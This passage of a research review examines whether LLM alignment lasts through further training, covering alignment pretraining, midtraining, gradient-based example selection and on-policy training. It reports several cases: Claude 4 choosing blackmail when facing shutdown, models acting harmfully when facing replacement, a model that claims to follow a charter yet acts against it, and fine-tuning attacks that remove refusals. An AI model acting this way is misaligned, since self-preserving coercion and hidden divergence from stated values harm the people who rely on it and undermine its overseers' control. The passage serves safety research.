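The durability of filtering is little evidence for or against elasticity. A filtered model has never learned the subject, so it has no earlier state to return to, and an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. Changing a chat model's behaviour can take far less training, because the model can already both answer and refuse. To test elasticity, researchers have to put a *behaviour* into pretraining and see whether it lasts.

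### Training on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put alignment into pretraining, citing elasticity as one reason. They also tested the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, which is that a model that learns from stories and articles about misbehaving AI may misbehave when told that it is an AI. A base model's *alignment prior* is their term for the mix of good and bad behaviour it draws on in that role.

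The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining, a shorter final stage of base-model training that uses longer, higher-quality documents. One model used ordinary text. Another used text filtered by a blocklist, which removed most documents about AI and many others, about 9% of the pretraining text in total. The remaining two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI makes the misaligned choice in one model's documents and the aligned choice in the other's. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO.

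The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Articles and podcasts about AI safety supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of misaligned choices in the February 2026 version of the paper. The two columns for post-trained models use the article questions, and the last column adds an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

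| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after post-training. Removing text about AI lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the article questions, but the difference shrank to 4 points after post-training without the instruction. The effect of filtering thus seems to last much less well for behaviour than for technical knowledge.

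The results for the misaligned documents fit poorly with the view that pretraining dominates. Training on these documents made the base model slightly worse on one set of questions, yet after identical post-training that model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that the model has learned to represent well. If so, the direction of the pretraining data doesn't reliably determine the direction of the final behaviour.

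Adding aligned documents reduced the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when they entered training. Some scores fell further. With aligned documents throughout pretraining, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this may be chance. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000. That is cheap for a small research model, but much larger models cost more to pretrain, so their developers wouldn't want to start over for every new idea.

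### Further training did not bring the old behaviour back

Tice and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of elasticity that use neither safety data nor its opposite. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If the models tended to revert, the misalignment rate of the one trained on misaligned documents should have risen from 27% back towards 51%. Instead, all the models generally kept the rates they had at the end of post-training.

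An early draft, released for comment, reported the opposite. After training on about 120 million tokens of similar data, the ordinary model and the one pretrained with misaligned documents returned to their base-model rates. The researchers presented this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data. The pattern disappeared when they used much more data and a slightly different mixture, and they now think they overinterpreted it.

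The later result counts against the broad claim that aligned models revert under almost any further training. Post-training used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data, so by the dataset-size argument the conditions favoured reversion. The multiple-choice questions came from midtraining, which should, if anything, have made reversion easier. But the test measured choices between two answers, so it could have missed a drift towards the base model's distribution that didn't change those choices.

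When Tice and colleagues instead fine-tuned the four models on harmful data (bad medical, financial or sports advice), all of them developed emergent misalignment. No version of pretraining consistently reduced it. The model pretrained on aligned documents had seen about 5.5 billion tokens of them, so it should have resisted this change better than the others if volume alone protected behaviour.

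Readers of the draft suspected that the documents worked because they resembled the test. Each article question had about 2,800 aligned documents on similar scenarios. Results on the textbook questions only partly address this concern, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on overlapping subjects. When Tice and colleagues instead used long fictional stories about admirable AI characters, the results were much worse than with the documents built around the test scenarios. They point out that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery. That is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but so is the other documents' resemblance to the test.

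Other readers worried that a good score might conceal a flaw. At present, a small flaw in training can make a model behave in obviously bad ways, which at least alerts its developers. A model with a strong prior towards good behaviour might acquire the same flaw but show it less plainly. Another objection was that a capable agent with goals of its own has reason to seek power whatever its training text says about AI. The researchers replied that removing such text would help test this, because a model that still sought power could not be imitating those examples.

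*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum discussion from June 2026, considers whether a capable model might recognise the synthetic documents as artificial and discount them. One reply is that the model would have to understand its own situation during pretraining or remember the documents in detail later. Even then, it would have little reason to single them out from the other synthetic text in its training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises the more basic objection that pretraining has only a minor influence on alignment, and that training in values and training in reasoning both matter much more.

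### What developers found in their own models

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic has used alignment documents in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. They began with a failure in Claude 4, which sometimes chose blackmail in a fictional scenario where engineers planned to shut it down. Their explanation is that safety training had mostly covered conversations, so when the model had to act through software tools, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

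In the blackmail scenario, the model behaved much as it would have before safety training because that training had never properly covered such situations. This differs from elasticity, the tendency of models to return to earlier behavior under further training, because nothing had undone the safety training. Better pretraining data could fill gaps in safety training even if models were not elastic.

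To test the explanation, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on stories about AI characters who act well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. They then gave the models a short stage of ordinary chat training. Training on a large set of both the stories and the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories concerned blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents also persisted through reinforcement learning.

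But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. A commenter on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the effect survives reinforcement learning that pushes the model in a different direction. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

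OpenAI had run a test closer to the one the commenter wanted, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned or misaligned documents. A third copy got neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through SFT and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

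The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks that required them to act. The misaligned documents sometimes led to better behaviour than the aligned ones. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment failures may help a model learn good behaviour later, which resembles Tice and colleagues' explanation for their odd result.

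The two companies' findings are compatible, because Anthropic used different documents, followed them with safety training, and tested them on a different model. But OpenAI's result is evidence against expecting a few hundred million tokens of good examples to protect a model through training that doesn't address safety.

### How little it can take to override midtraining

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of fragility with an invented task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either maximise profit or follow a charter of rules. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one of the two motives, and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after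 training on 190 million tokens of charter documents.

They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse test, the rate at which a profit-seeking model chose profit fell from 92% to 46%. The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but by either figure the midtraining documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens.

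The comparison makes midtraining look somewhat weaker than it is. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that showed which one the trainers wanted. A model that learns efficiently should give them a lot of weight. Even so, token counts alone clearly don't predict which data will influence the model more.

The model still described the charter's rules and claimed to prefer them about as often as before, but it chose profit in practice. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then made the profitable choice. Knowledge from midtraining outlasted the behaviour here, so asking a model about its values would be a poor way to check whether they had survived.

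### Volume, timing or variety

More text helps in some settings. Kutasov and colleagues found lower blackmail rates with larger sets of documents and expect further gains. But when Baines and colleagues varied midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, the composition of the later fine-tuning data generally mattered more than the amount of midtraining.

Tice and colleagues' other models allow a rough comparison of when to add the aligned documents. Depending on the model, they added them throughout base-model training, during midtraining only, or in a short extra stage after it. They repeated this with the corpus from which they removed most text about AI. Each cell gives the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions before and after post-training.

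| When the aligned documents entered | Synthetic tokens | Ordinary corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% → 13.2% | 4.2% → 15.6% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% → 24.2% | 2.3% → 20.4% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% → 15.2% | 2.8% → 11.9% |

Documents spread throughout training held up best in the ordinary corpus, which seems to support early placement, but those introduced latest held up best in the filtered corpus. Using eleven times as much text made no consistent difference, and because the larger quantity always went with the earlier start, the table doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of timing. Sam and colleagues' study has the same problem, because a model that begins the safety treatment later also gets less of it.

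One reader of the draft guessed that fine-tuning an ordinary model on the same documents would have about as lasting an effect as pretraining on them. The bottom row reports a similar experiment, and its result mostly supports the guess. Geodesic Research, the group that led the study, has since moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining. It now says that alignment pretraining is not a complete solution for models that go through production post-training, and it is testing how well a good starting point lasts through reinforcement learning.

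The evidence that content matters is cleaner because some experiments hold the amount of text fixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents explaining a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of that behaviour. With equal numbers of tokens, adding either reasons or more detailed rules to a specification worked better than only stating the rules. Across tests of whether models facing replacement would act harmfully, the full method reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B.

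These gains may partly reflect a shortage of later training. With enough fine-tuning examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the midtraining documents. Both versions of the model approached zero misalignment, though, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

Midtraining also has a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning leaves out. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning, midtraining raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when they replaced midtraining examples of the two rules in action with the same amount of description. Some of midtraining's apparent effect may therefore come from demonstrations of the desired behaviour written as documents.

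Researchers could separate the effect of volume from that of timing by giving copies of one model the same documents in the same quantity early in pretraining, at the end of it, or after post-training. Other copies would get different quantities at the same point, or the same number of tokens covering a wider range of situations. The researchers would then bring all the copies to the same misalignment rate and count how many neutral or harmful examples it took to change each copy's behaviour.

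The dataset-size argument doesn't take the order of training into account, so it implies that the effects of equal amounts of alignment documents will last equally long wherever in training the documents are placed. If the effects of early documents lasted longer, pretraining would have a special role, but its size could not be the reason.

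## Making post-training alignment last

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining whenever they want to change a model's behaviour, so most need alignment that lasts even when they add it afterwards. If elasticity is right, they are working against a very large difference in the amount of data. Ji and colleagues compare a model to springs joined end to end. When somebody pulls on the chain, a stiff spring stretches a little and a soft one stretches a lot, and stiffness times stretch is the same for both. In the analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset is the stretch:

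$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\cdot|\Delta D_{\text{KL},1}| = |\mathcal{D}_2|\cdot|\Delta D_{\text{KL},2}|.$$

Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during it. By this rule, further training would shift their models about 140 times as far relative to the alignment data as relative to the pretraining data. A lasting method would have to reduce that ratio, choose further training that barely shifts the model, or change how the weights respond to further training.

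### What Ji and colleagues propose

In an appendix, Ji and colleagues suggest giving different alignment targets similar amounts of data. If a developer uses 100,000 examples of helpfulness and 10,000 of safety, the spring rule predicts that later training will change the model's fit to the safety examples ten times as much as its fit to the helpfulness examples. With equal amounts, it predicts the same change for both.

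This does little about pretraining, which is still far larger than both. The theorem treats all the data as one mixture, and raising post-training from 4 billion tokens to 55 billion would enlarge that mixture by only about 9%, so it would reduce the damage from each further example by less than a tenth. The advice also conflicts with rebound. If more safety training speeds the return to the base model, a developer who balanced the targets by adding safety data might make safety easier to remove. Cutting the helpfulness data instead would avoid this, but might make the model less helpful.

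The second proposal is to treat an update as a constrained optimisation problem. The developer decides how much of the old alignment the model may lose, then calculates how much new data can be used within that limit. The theorem isn't yet enough for this calculation, because it gives the ratio of two rates and leaves out the constants. It also assumes that each dataset has its own independent distribution, which Ji and colleagues see as the main obstacle, since real datasets mix features. For example, a conversation in which the assistant politely declines a request teaches the model both to be polite and to refuse.

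They present both proposals as directions for later work and test neither. A developer could still use the second without the theorem, by measuring how much alignment is lost in small trial runs.

### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach and colleagues apply elasticity to single examples. They suspect that the examples with the largest gradients do most to pull a model back towards pretraining, so they leave those examples out. For each batch of training data, their algorithm

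1. computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68%;
2. computes the size of the gradient, $G_i = \lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i\rVert$, for each remaining example;
3. trains on the examples whose $G_i$ is closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the batch.

They fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA makes each task use different directions in weight space.

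| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Selecting medium-sized gradients cut unsafe answers by more than half in every model. Average performance on the new tasks stayed level for LLaMA and improved for the other two models. Selecting the smallest gradients preserved safety even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Gradient clipping, a standard technique that limits the size of each update, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers only to 31.2%. Selecting gradients by size made training take about 50% longer.

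The method doesn't depend on elasticity being true, because it uses only the size of the gradient, not its direction. It may mostly be filtering examples by answer length. In an audit of 10,000 instructions, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest. When a loss is averaged over tokens, one surprising token counts about 18 times as much in an 11-token answer as in a 200-token one. Selecting examples by answer length alone would be an easy control to run. If it worked as well, the explanation would be closer to that of Qi and colleagues, who blame large updates at the first few tokens.

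The order of the datasets mattered about as much as the method. When Bach and colleagues moved the mathematics dataset later in the sequence, LLaMA's rate of unsafe answers under random selection fell from 31.9% to 7.8% in one order and 15.5% in another. When they selected examples with middling gradients instead, the rate fell to about 1% in both orders. The dataset-size theorem can't explain the effect of order because it doesn't take order into account.

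### Training on the model's own outputs

In SFT, a model learns from answers someone else wrote, some of which it would almost never have given. *On-policy* training instead uses answers the model has just generated. Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually on-policy. The model attempts a question several times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

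In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. SFT and RL could reach similar performance on the new task, but SFT lowered the model's scores on older benchmarks while RL hardly changed them. They attribute this difference to RL finding a solution close to the starting model.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 30% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest distribution that is always right keeps the two correct answers in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the original is 1.32 bits. If an SFT dataset contains only the second answer, a successfully trained model is also always right, but its divergence is 3.32 bits, 2.5 times as large.

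Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the starting model. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language model. When they trained the classifier with SFT on labels chosen to minimize this divergence, it forgot even less than with RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the model close to where it started, which other methods can also do.

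In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on five others, in percentage points. Negative numbers are gains.

| Model | Method | Trained on instructions | Trained on general knowledge | Trained on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
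| Llama 3.2 1B | RL | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | RL | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RL | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

SFT still caused severe forgetting when the model generated its correct answers only once, before training. Generating new answers before each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting, and did so more efficiently than full RL. Chen and colleagues also find that KL divergence predicts forgetting less closely than *RL's Razor* suggests, with a correlation of 0.52. In their simulations, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

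Neither study settles whether safety survives. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusal, and their closest benchmark, TruthfulQA, concerns common misconceptions. Two of the five other tasks in Chen and colleagues' average were safety tests, but the results combine them with the rest. A ten-point loss on one of five tests lowers the average by only two points, so the RL figures make a collapse in safety unlikely but do not rule out a moderate decline.

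Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested safety directly. They examined Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after RL on mathematics or coding, and report that safety held steady or improved on five sets of harmful prompts. They also derive a limit on the change in safety for each prompt:

$$|\Delta_{\text{safety}}| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,\, e^{g/\beta})|}{\mathbb{E}[e^{g/\beta}]}.$$

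Here $s$ is how safe a way of answering is, $g$ is its chance of earning the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

No answer to a dangerous request earns a mathematics reward, so the formula predicts no loss. But harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal because training on some prompts changes the answers to others, and the formula leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, but they have two weaknesses. The SFT models in the comparison came from other groups and were trained on different data. Cho and colleagues also ran their own RL on school mathematics, which often does little damage to refusal even under SFT.

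On-policy training can also be the way a model *acquires* its alignment. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used it for safety training and found a smaller cost to reasoning, but they did not measure how long the safety lasts. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, did. An ordinary model, the student, writes a response $\hat{y}$ to a safety prompt $x$. At each position $l$, training moves the student's next-token probabilities $p_l$ towards the probabilities $q_l$ of a second model, the teacher:

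$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_l \mathrm{KL}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)\Big].$$

The teacher was the model that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on rewritten, safer text. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against a 1.7-billion-parameter student before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| How the student learned safety | Before | After |
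|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Own responses, teacher with ordinary pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Teacher's responses, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Own responses, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

All four students started from the same base model, so a pull towards its pretraining distribution can't by itself explain why one kept its safety so much better. The last two scored almost the same before fine-tuning, which again shows that this score is a poor guide to durability. The advantage was smaller for Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It disappeared when a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The student then did no better than the one with ordinary safety training, while the teacher remained much safer than both.

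### Training against tampering

Unlike the methods so far, tamper-resistant training is meant to work even if whoever trains the model next doesn't want it to stay safe. The best-known example is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

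TAR did not hold up when Qi and colleagues retested it. Simulated attacks cover only some of what an attacker might try, and the attacker can search for a method they missed.

Shang and colleagues took a different approach to dangerous knowledge, training a student model with one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* as its teacher. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the student's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, compared with a rise from 28.1% to 36.3% for a standard unlearning method. Because the fine-tuning was not an attempt to recover the knowledge, this shows resistance only to accidental recovery.

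A safeguard that withstood strong attacks would be a counterexample to elasticity, at least for that model and behaviour, because no small dataset could restore the original state. Safeguards' failures so far do not prove elasticity, since an attack can succeed even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

### Consequences for three kinds of developer

A developer that updates its own model controls the data, the training settings and the final tests. The fragility of alignment, whatever its cause, is reason enough to repeat the safety tests after every update and to prefer on-policy training or gentler settings where they work. The developer can also put some safety training last, because a few safety examples can restore refusal.

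If models are elastic, the base model's behaviour would also predict the eventual behaviour of a model whose alignment isn't maintained, and extra safety training before an update could backfire. There is little evidence for relying on either prediction. Tice and colleagues' models kept their behaviour through further training on unrelated data, and the rebound experiments used only data that directly opposed the earlier training.

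A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls the training method, but its customers choose the data. The company can filter that data, limit how much training changes the first few tokens of the model's responses, and test each model before the customer gets it. These precautions make sense if alignment is fragile for any reason. The theorem behind elasticity would also suggest limiting the number of examples, because it treats the size of the new dataset as what matters. That limit would be weak protection, since an attack needs few harmful examples.

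Offering RL instead of SFT doesn't solve the problem if customers can write the reward. *Bait* (2026) reports that RL with a harmful reward damages safety more than SFT on harmful data, and leaves the model's abilities intact. RL keeps the model close to the starting model, which protects useful skills in ordinary training but may also make a misaligned model more capable of doing harm.

Ji and colleagues warn that somebody could return even a carefully audited open-weight model to its state before alignment "at minimal cost". Whether or not models resist alignment, it is fragile enough that a publisher should assume refusals will not last, and judge the release by what the model can do after a determined attempt to remove them. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way by adversarially fine-tuning them.

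The publisher has to test the attacked model itself, because an attacked model can become more harmful than its base model rather than just reverting to it, as elasticity might suggest. In tests by Qi and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so an audit of the base model would not have shown the worst case. The publisher also can't recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas a service can withdraw a bad model.

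### Whether larger models rebound more

Ji and colleagues found that rebound grew with model size, mainly among small models. If this trend continued to the largest models, each update or round of training on customer data would undo more of their alignment, and post-training would become less reliable as models became more capable.

Earlier research does not clearly show how scale affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues write that larger models and more pretraining make forgetting less severe, while Bach and colleagues write that forgetting gets worse with scale. Both cite the same 2023 study.

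The newer results show no steady trend with size among small models. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the success rate of harmful requests by 11.6 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 18.2 in a 3-billion one and 16.2 in an 8-billion one. The smallest of Bach and colleagues' three models lost the least safety, but it also came from a newer generation. In Chen and colleagues' table, SFT caused more forgetting in the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the 1-billion one, and about the same amount in the two Qwen models, but the larger models were trained with a learning rate 20 times lower. RL caused almost no forgetting at either size.

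Evidence from larger models shows that scale doesn't prevent the problem. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, which weakened refusal in many of them, and narrow training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. Baines and colleagues found that a small number of conflicting examples made even a 110-billion-parameter model mostly stop following its charter. But Cho and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model stayed safe through RL on mathematics.

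None of these studies directly tests the prediction, which would require varying the amount of safety training at several sizes of one model family. The results from Baines and colleagues fit the simpler explanation that larger models learn more from each example of any kind. Their 110-billion-parameter model was easy to override, but it was also more likely than a 27-billion-parameter model to follow the rules that appeared only in midtraining.

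If that explanation is right, counting the examples it takes to damage a model would exaggerate the problem for developers who update their own models. If a larger model loses its refusals after half as many examples as a smaller one, but also learns the new task from half as many, it loses no more safety in an update than the smaller model does. The useful measure for these developers is how much safety a model loses for each gain on the new task. Attackers don't face this trade-off, but they already need only about a hundred examples for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger rebound at larger sizes would make their task only slightly easier.
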